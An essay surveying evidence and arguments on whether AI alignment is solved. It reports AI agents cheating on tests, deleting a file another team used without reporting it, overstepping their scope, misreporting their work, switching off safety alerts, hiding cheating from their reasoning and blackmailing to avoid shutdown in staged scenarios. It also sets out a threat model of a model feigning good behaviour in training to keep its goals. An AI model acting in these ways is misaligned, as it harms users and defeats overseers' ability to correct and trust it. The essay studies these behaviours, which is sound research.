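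Every model sometimes tried to cheat. In one task that staff had accidentally made impossible, a model tried to get into the institute's systems from outside, though it did no damage. The monitor misses some cases, so the real rates of cheating are probably higher than the measured rates.

More capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less than weaker ones. This result fits poorly with the argument from understanding. More capable models presumably understand rules better, so if misunderstanding were the main cause of cheating, they should cheat less. AISI infers that capability isn't the only influence, and that how developers train a model affects cheating a good deal.

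Some of the misconduct looks like misunderstanding. When the institute asked models about their conduct afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often described prohibited actions as allowed. But explaining the concept of cheating would not help in other cases, where a model's written reasoning raised the question of whether an action would be cheating and the model then took that action.

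Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures cheating on more ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Some of the results were:

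| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures are fairly uncertain. Faisal reports a margin of 1.2% to 7.8% around the score of Claude Opus 5.5, so the order near the top could easily change, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Differences in understanding don't seem to explain it either. Gemini 3.8 Flash may well be worse at understanding text than GPT-6.2 Astra, but it would have to be extremely bad at it to misunderstand more than half its tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on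 them. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

The 0.8% cheating rate and the drop from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 are hard to reconcile with the view that alignment is hopeless. How reassuring the rate is depends on how many jobs the agents do. If an agent's ordinary jobs offered the same temptations to cheat as the test, and each job were independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 jobs would be about 55%.

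### A teammate who cheats

Experiments on groups of agents come closer to isolating the cause, because they hold the model and task fixed and change only what the agent has seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and an agent cheated if it tricked an automated check instead of doing the task.

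When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, including models that rarely cheated alone. When agents were later given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

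A defender of the argument from understanding can reply that the 94% may have been reading people's wishes quite well, since an agent may reasonably conclude that the people in charge don't mind a cheat they accept. That reply doesn't explain why most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", or why 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, because those agents had good evidence that somebody did mind.

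The experiments also show that a model that scores low as a single agent may not score low in a large team. A company that runs a model in large teams would therefore need to test it in teams.

### From the laboratory to the help desk

Evidence from everyday use is plentiful but hard to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. A language model sorted them by type and severity, and rated the harm as negligible or minor in about 79% of them and severe in 121. The collection shows what kinds of failure users notice, but it can't show how often agents fail, because nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks went well in the same period, and people seldom post about an agent that did as they asked.

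The largest named category, at 43%, is overeagerness, in which an agent does more than its user wanted. Some of these agents probably misjudged how much the user wanted done, so the old problem of interpreting instructions partly remains.

OpenAI ran into something similar with GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled its planned October 2026 release after internal tests. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it told users about the work it had done. The reduced laziness and the overstepping may be connected, since an agent that tries harder to finish a job has more occasions to exceed its permission. The problem with how it reported its work is harder to explain by eagerness. The Wall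 Street Journal reported more deception than in the model's predecessor, including cases where the model did not accurately disclose its own actions. A better grasp of English is unlikely to fix this, because an agent needs little of it to say what it has just done.

GPT-6.2 Astra appeared seven weeks after that cancellation and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. The two companies used different tests, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI repaired the particular faults, but it shows that a developer can withhold one model and soon produce another that behaves well on an outside measure. Rates of misbehavior can also rise from one model to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

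Alignment therefore passes the failure test much more clearly than the relevance version of the frame problem did in 1985, when the best-known failures were those of imaginary robots. Models can usually guess what an instruction means, although nobody has written down the rules for doing so, and in that sense the problem has mostly been bypassed. But knowing what people want was always separate from being motivated to act on it, and most of the failures above concern motivation. When a check rewards something other than what the user wanted, a model that understands both still has to favour what the user wanted.

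### Leike's memo

Leike's optimism is worth taking seriously because he had recently been worried. Early in 2025, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning lied, cheated on tests and, in staged scenarios, were mostly willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about it at Anthropic, but says in *Alignment is not solved* that the memo "didn't age well".

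He relies mainly on automated auditing. One model receives a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model under test into behaving badly, and another model judges the result. By this measure, which he calls very imperfect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5 from November was better still. His colleagues used a simple remedy for blackmail and similar conduct. They added some training examples and prompts, and the rate fell to "essentially 0" and stayed there.

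A model might score well only because it recognises a test. Leike reports that his colleagues found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests. When they removed the data, the model became less aware of being tested and also less misaligned, the opposite of what one would expect if it had behaved well only because it recognised tests. Leike was describing only Anthropic's models, and he wrote in January 2026, before the incidents of that summer.

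Other evidence from that period partly supports his view. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules, but adds that the improvement has not kept up with the stakes. If failures become ten times rarer but the average failure becomes a hundred times more damaging, the expected damage is ten times higher, although a chart of failure rates would show only improvement.

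### Steam engines and moon landings

Hubinger, like Leike, thinks current models are "pretty well aligned", and both call the alignment of superhuman systems unsolved. They disagree about how much we can learn about that harder problem from the recent success.

Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah. It runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, a notoriously hard question in the theory of computation. If alignment only requires finding bad behaviour and training it away, Hubinger puts it near the steam engine and expects developers to manage. But he thinks it may well be as hard as Apollo, because two sources of difficulty have hardly been tested.

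One is oversight. When people can read a transcript and see whether something is wrong, they can correct it and try again. When a system's work is too complex for them to follow, they no longer have a correct answer to measure it against. Leike says developers are still working "on easy mode", and that improving a superhuman model would be like trying to raise a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust.

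The other is long-term goals. Suppose a company trains a model to run a business for years and rewards it for profit:

1. Money, influence and staying in operation all help with profit, so training favours a model that seeks them.
2. With enough of this training, the model becomes a consistent agent that pursues goals over the long run.
3. An agent like that has a reason to behave well during training, whatever its goals are, so that nobody changes them.
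4. Since it already behaves well, further training on results has nothing to correct.

In 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, the highest of the three he considered. At the end of 2025 he still found it the most worrying, and he thought hardly anyone had yet trained models this way. The argument depends mostly on the second step. Optimists can point out that people who warned about AI earlier expected capable machines to be ruthless maximisers, and that today's models, though very capable, mostly aren't. Hubinger would answer that current training mostly draws out characters the model had already learned from text, and that much more of it might create something new.

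Some of what he described has already changed. He thought the misaligned behaviour seen so far was easy to catch because models wrote out their bad reasoning in full. By July 2026, AISI had found that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning. He also thought people could still review models' actions directly, with other models helping mainly because of the length. By Faisal's account, the agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages, too many for a person to read quickly. Both observations make it harder to rule out hidden long-term goals by inspection, though neither shows that the models had such goals.

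### Handing over the research

Leike thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to align a superintelligence for them. He expects them to be able to check its work because it is in their own field. He thought such a model was close, since Claude already wrote almost all of his team's research code. Hubinger supports the plan but doubts that it lets people avoid the hard parts. The automated researcher has to be aligned too, its makers have to know what they want it to find, and in a race between companies it may not have time to finish.

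The plan depends on work that is hard to score. Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on getting models to do well at "fuzzy" tasks, where success is a matter of judgement, and much research is made up of such tasks. A commenter on his post argues that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, scattered through thousands of small decisions about what to plot and what to ignore.

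Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He estimates that international coordination and serious investment could lower the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. That is an optimistic view of whether the problem can be reduced, but 7% would still be an extraordinary risk to accept.

The automated researchers would probably work in teams and build on one another's results. Vaid's agents also worked that way, and rejecting a bad result did not stop the others from copying it. A laboratory that delegates its alignment research would need to catch a flawed result and also keep it away from the other agents.

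## Does alignment dissolve because values differ and safety depends on context?

A machine that understood everyone perfectly would still have to choose when two people wanted incompatible things. It could also cause harm by doing exactly what its user wanted, if the user was a thief. Some critics conclude that alignment is an ongoing task rather than a problem that can be solved. Others say that people share no set of values for a machine to be aligned with, or that safety depends more on the institutions around a model than on the model itself.

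### A job that never ends

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay from 2025, compares a paper that solves alignment to one called "How to Achieve Permanent Marital Bliss". The argument of *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* runs roughly as follows:

1. A solution needs a fixed target that somebody can write down.
2. The possible targets conflict. They include users' wishes, shareholders' interests, majority opinion, the developers' own values and an objective morality.
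3. People, AI systems and their surroundings all keep changing.
4. Therefore alignment is something people maintain, like a marriage or a peace, and not something they solve.

LaCroix also called talk of solving alignment a category mistake, on the different ground that alignment comes in degrees.

The third premise is plainly true. But to show that the problem is confused, the argument also needs the premise that a task without an end can't be well posed, and one of the essay's own examples, the economy, counts against that. Nobody has solved the economy, and the Bank of England's job of controlling inflation never ends. But anyone can check whether the Bank is doing that job, because the British government sets it an inflation target of 2%, and the governor has to write a public letter whenever inflation is more than one percentage point off.

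Control engineers design machines for jobs like this. Suppose a radar dish has to follow an aeroplane. Each second a motor removes a fixed share k of the angle between the dish and the plane, and then the plane moves by up to D degrees. If the error is now e degrees, a second later it is at most

(1 − k) × e + D

Let k be 0.5 and D be 2, and let the dish start on target. The largest possible error is 2 degrees after one second, 3 after two and 3.5 after three, and it never exceeds 4. For any k above 0 and up to 1, the limit is D/k.

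An engineer can therefore define success, for instance as an error of no more than 4 degrees, without mentioning a motor, so the problem passes the success test. It also meets two of Hadamard's three conditions. A working design exists, and a small error in the data makes only a small difference to the result, since a sensor error of up to 1 degree raises the limit from 4 degrees to 5. The solution isn't unique, because any k from 0.5 to 1 works, but it doesn't need to be. The engineer has solved the problem once the proof is finished, even though the dish will go on following planes for as long as it works.

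The proof depends on a sensor with a known margin of error, a plane with a known top speed and a motor that is strong enough. In the radar example, a motor with a k of 0.1 instead of 0.5 would raise the limit from 4 degrees to 20. Equivalents are harder to find for alignment. The essay mentions an update, trained on user feedback, that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. Many users rated the flattering model highly, so their ratings were a sensor that partly measured the wrong thing. The essay also describes how hard it is to keep ten-year-old children aligned with a parent's values, and predicts that we will have less influence over machines that are cleverer, faster and more numerous than people.

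A dish that points the wrong way can also turn back, but an AI system that seized power might leave nobody able to correct it. Engineers face the same kind of problem when they design controls to keep a plane from stalling close to the ground, where it has no room to recover. The controls must keep the plane within a safe region at all times. That requirement is clear, but designers can't learn to meet it by failing a few times in service.

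One reader of the essay asked whether an automated system that was good at managing, maintaining and negotiating would itself be the solution. It would, much as the motor and its controller are for the dish. But people would first need to know that the system was negotiating on their behalf, and establishing that is the original problem.

The essay doesn't abandon that problem. Its author wants "the best alignment techniques possible" and proposes to call the aim "Successfully Navigating AI Co-evolution". By the identity test, the argument counts only against the idea that a solution is a technique somebody publishes once and everybody then applies. Christiano's definition doesn't require such a technique. It concerns what a system is trying to do, and people can ask that question repeatedly. The new name can replace the old one only if it covers the same work, so the essay renames alignment,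 although its point that success has to last is useful.

A fuller copy of *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* cites the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who counts AI safety among the "wicked" problems that Rittel and Webber described. That doesn't make alignment unreal either, since poverty is wicked in the same sense and is still a real problem. In the comments on that copy, a reader answers "aligned to whom?" with a rule that most societies already follow, which lets adults run their own lives as long as they don't seriously harm others. The reader adds that AI companies' usage policies mostly amount to the same rule. People with different values can all live under such a rule, and some researchers want to rebuild alignment on rules of this kind.

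### The bus driver's religion

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that an AI system should satisfy people's preferences, added together when there are several people. The usual argument for adding them up is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of rational choice, that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system must then rank outcomes by

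w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where each U is one person's utility and each w is a fixed weight.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to compare one person's utility with another's. Suppose Ann and Ben share an office. Ann gives an open window 3 points and a closed one 0, while Ben gives the open window 0 and the closed one 2. With equal weights, the window should be open, by 3 points to 2. Ben's numbers multiplied by 10 would fit his choices just as well, but then the window should be closed, by 20 points to 3. Watching Ann and Ben can't show which scale is right, so somebody has to decide how much each person's wishes count.

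Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people's preferences change, sometimes because a machine has changed them, and that people in oppressive conditions may learn to want less. They add that even one person can't compare every pair of options. Finally, they argue that a single machine that served all of humanity impartially would conflict with the interests of any company able to build it and would concentrate enormous power.

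They would have each AI system meet the standards of its role instead, with everyone affected having a say in what those standards are. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit when it isn't sure what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm other people. This avoids much disagreement. Two passengers of opposed religions can rely on the same bus driver, because the job doesn't require an opinion about which religion is right.

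Developers already do something similar, although they describe it as learning preferences. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it would improve their own lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat such ratings as evidence about a standard, and evidence can mislead. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that could write copyrighted stories. If the standard includes fairness to the copyright holders, they may deserve a veto even if most users want such a model.

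Role standards do better on the success test than "human values" does, because an inspector can check whether a car stopped at a red light without settling whose values count. But two parts of the old problem remain. An assistant's role includes finding out what its particular user wants, so it still has the difficult task of inferring wishes from behaviour. The system also has to comply with the standards, and having rules doesn't guarantee that, since the models that cheated in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests also had rules to follow.

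Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accurately describe their proposal as a "reframing of the targets" of alignment. It passes the replacement test wherever people with different values can agree on what a job requires. Where people can't agree, the proposal is to use the standards they would hypothetically agree on, or to let each side run its own system if outsiders would hardly notice. That leaves the cases where one side's system seriously harms the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that disagreement is more dangerous there, and hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

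### The astronomer and the tailor

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, use the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker's role itself is in dispute, and they don't expect people ever to agree about the case. They think much work on alignment rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that reasonable people with enough time and information would end up with the same values. One example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can drop and still have a consistent geometry.

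Without the axiom, they say, an AI researcher should work less like an astronomer looking for a distant truth and more like a tailor sewing a quilt from cloth that doesn't match. They replace the question "How do we align AI with human values?" with "How can we live together?" and say explicitly that the two aren't equivalent. Legislators pass laws without agreeing about what is good, because they have procedures and mostly follow them. Context matters too. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from a program that helps comedians and unacceptable from one that answers technical support calls, even if both run on the same model. They therefore argue that AI systems should know more about their setting and keep adjusting to feedback, that communities should be able to adapt the systems they use, and that several overlapping authorities should share the decisions.

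If people wouldn't converge, then the question of which values they would converge on has no answer, just as there is no answer to how fast the Earth moves through the ether. Of these arguments, this one comes closest to dissolving a version of alignment. The evidence for it is only suggestive, because it shows that disagreements survive education, information and time to think, while the axiom concerns ideal conditions that nobody has observed. By the identity test, the argument doesn't affect intent alignment, because an assistant can do what its Christian user intends and a copy of it can do what a Buddhist user intends without the two users converging.

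Leibo and colleagues keep much of the old problem. The supplier of the underlying model would still maintain "fundamental safety guardrails". They assume that any goal simple enough to write into a machine will differ from what people really want, and ask how to stop that difference from causing violent instability. They also still worry about systems that seek power, but as part of a broader worry about concentrated power, whether human or artificial. Their remedy is to spread power out and to use monitoring and punishment.

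Punishment works on an agent that minds it and can't avoid it. If a system learns to conceal what it does, the feedback trains it to conceal better. Leibo and colleagues recognise this danger and reply that feedback should be decentralised and grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate it. This fairly describes what is needed, but doesn't yet explain how to build it.

They also do not assume that people will converge on matters of fact, which creates a difficulty for their own scheme. A regulator, a company and a church may disagree indefinitely about how closely to monitor an AI agent, but to govern it together they have to agree on whether the agent switched the monitoring off.

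In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Naam (2026) supports a related policy of spreading AI as widely as possible, arguing that concentrated power is the greatest risk. Having many systems does stop a single faulty one from controlling everything, but their ability to restrain each other depends on their going wrong separately. In Vaid's experiments, however, agents that saw a teammate cheat usually did the same.

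"How can we live together?" reframes alignment as part of a wider question that better accommodates lasting disagreement. To answer that question, people still need machines that keep to whatever arrangement they reach.

### An email that could be marketing

A bank employee and a password thief could both ask a language model for the same friendly message urging customers to log in to their accounts. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor discuss a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The thief's email is harmful because of the rest of the scheme, which the model has no access to. A developer could give the model far more information about its users, but this would break a basic rule of computer security, that each part of a system should have access only to what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer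 to rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which already work against human thieves.

This is convincing as an argument about misuse, but a model that helps the thief is still aligned by Christiano's definition. The example shows that alignment with the user isn't enough for safety, but getting a machine to do what its user intends could still be a real and difficult problem.

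Narayanan and Kapoor treat misalignment separately, as a system's acting against the intent of its developer or user, and they have other reasons for thinking that the main defences lie outside the model:

- Organisations try a system on minor work before they trust it with important work. A robot that was told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible, and stole them, would not get a second errand.
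- A capable system is dangerous only if it also has power, and people can limit its power with audits, restricted access, automatic cut-offs and a preference for actions that someone can reverse.
- Deception is an engineering problem. Better AI also helps developers detect it, and they can examine the inside of their own systems.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements settled whether it would, but no measurement could settle the risk of a nuclear war in the same way.

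The argument from trial runs has had a mixed record since. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, much as the argument implies. But a developer is usually the first to use its own models, sometimes in sensitive settings, and the agent that switched off OpenAI's safety alerts already had enough access to do so.

### From "normal" to "only one part"

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. They restate their main claim as a causal one, that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so there are many points at which to intervene. In their view, many limits on a system's power are, and should be, outside the system, so that it can't escape them by improving its own design.

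In February 2026 the Berkman Klein Center (2026) announced a paper whose authors include both men. It proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, a difference that matters to anyone building a procedure around the agent. An agent that always succeeds at the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the other is 90% accurate, and so is one that fails at random on a tenth of its attempts at all ten. An office can give the first agent's bad task to a person, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

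In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds unless there is some future discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards such self-improvement. They want a wide range of defences, "of which alignment is only one part", and they think the most neglected part is resilience, society's ability to absorb what goes wrong. This changes their position little, since the original essay also said it wasn't against model alignment, but it does rule out the reading that they think there is nothing to align.

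Some of their allies go further. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace the fear of machines with their own goals to the science fiction of the 1990s and call its survival a scandal. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that talk of rogue minds misdirects public concern and derails policy, which may well be true of some policy debates. But an idea's origin in fiction doesn't make it false, and the failures that AI developers now report don't depend on whether anyone calls the system a mind.

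### Two signatures on a payment

Institutions make rules, and somebody has to carry them out. A bank might require two people to approve every large payment. If each approver misses one fraudulent payment in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, one in 10,000 will get past both. If two copies of the same model approve the payments instead, and they miss the same ones, the second approval adds nothing and one fraudulent payment in a hundred gets through. If another copy prepares the payments and has a reason to get a fraudulent one approved, it may be able to work out which ones the approvers will miss.

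The bank's rule is good in each case, but how much protection it gives depends on whether the systems that apply it are aligned, so that they try to follow it rather than look for ways round it. Filters and audits stop outsiders in much the same way whether or not the bank's own systems are aligned. They can therefore replace alignment as a defence against phishing, but not fully when the untrustworthy party works inside the bank.

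A bank could keep people in the approving jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to consist increasingly of controlling AI. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, knows of no reason why AI couldn't do that work too, including managing other AIs. Competition would probably push banks to use AI for it, because people are slow and expensive. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* makes a similar point about chief executives. It describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee them leaving most big decisions to AI systems, and an executive who nearly always accepts an AI's advice has little control in practice.

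*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to an earlier article by Narayanan and Kapoor, sensibly argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that a rule excluding either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent discussion of a range of defences is compatible with this view.

By the identity test, *AI as Normal Technology* answers the question of how a society can stay safe while it uses AI, rather than how to get an AI system to do what people intend. It reframes safety and gives alignment a smaller part in it, but it doesn't dissolve the alignment problem.

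How small the part can be depends on whether people will keep enough power over AI systems to enforce limits from outside. Christiano doubts they will. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates a one-in-three chance that, unless developers slow down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre might have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. Limits introduced at deployment would then come too late, and safety would depend on having made a machine that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it". He gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control such a machine. Narayanan's framework makes an exception for a discontinuity of this kind, so much of their disagreement is about whether one is coming.
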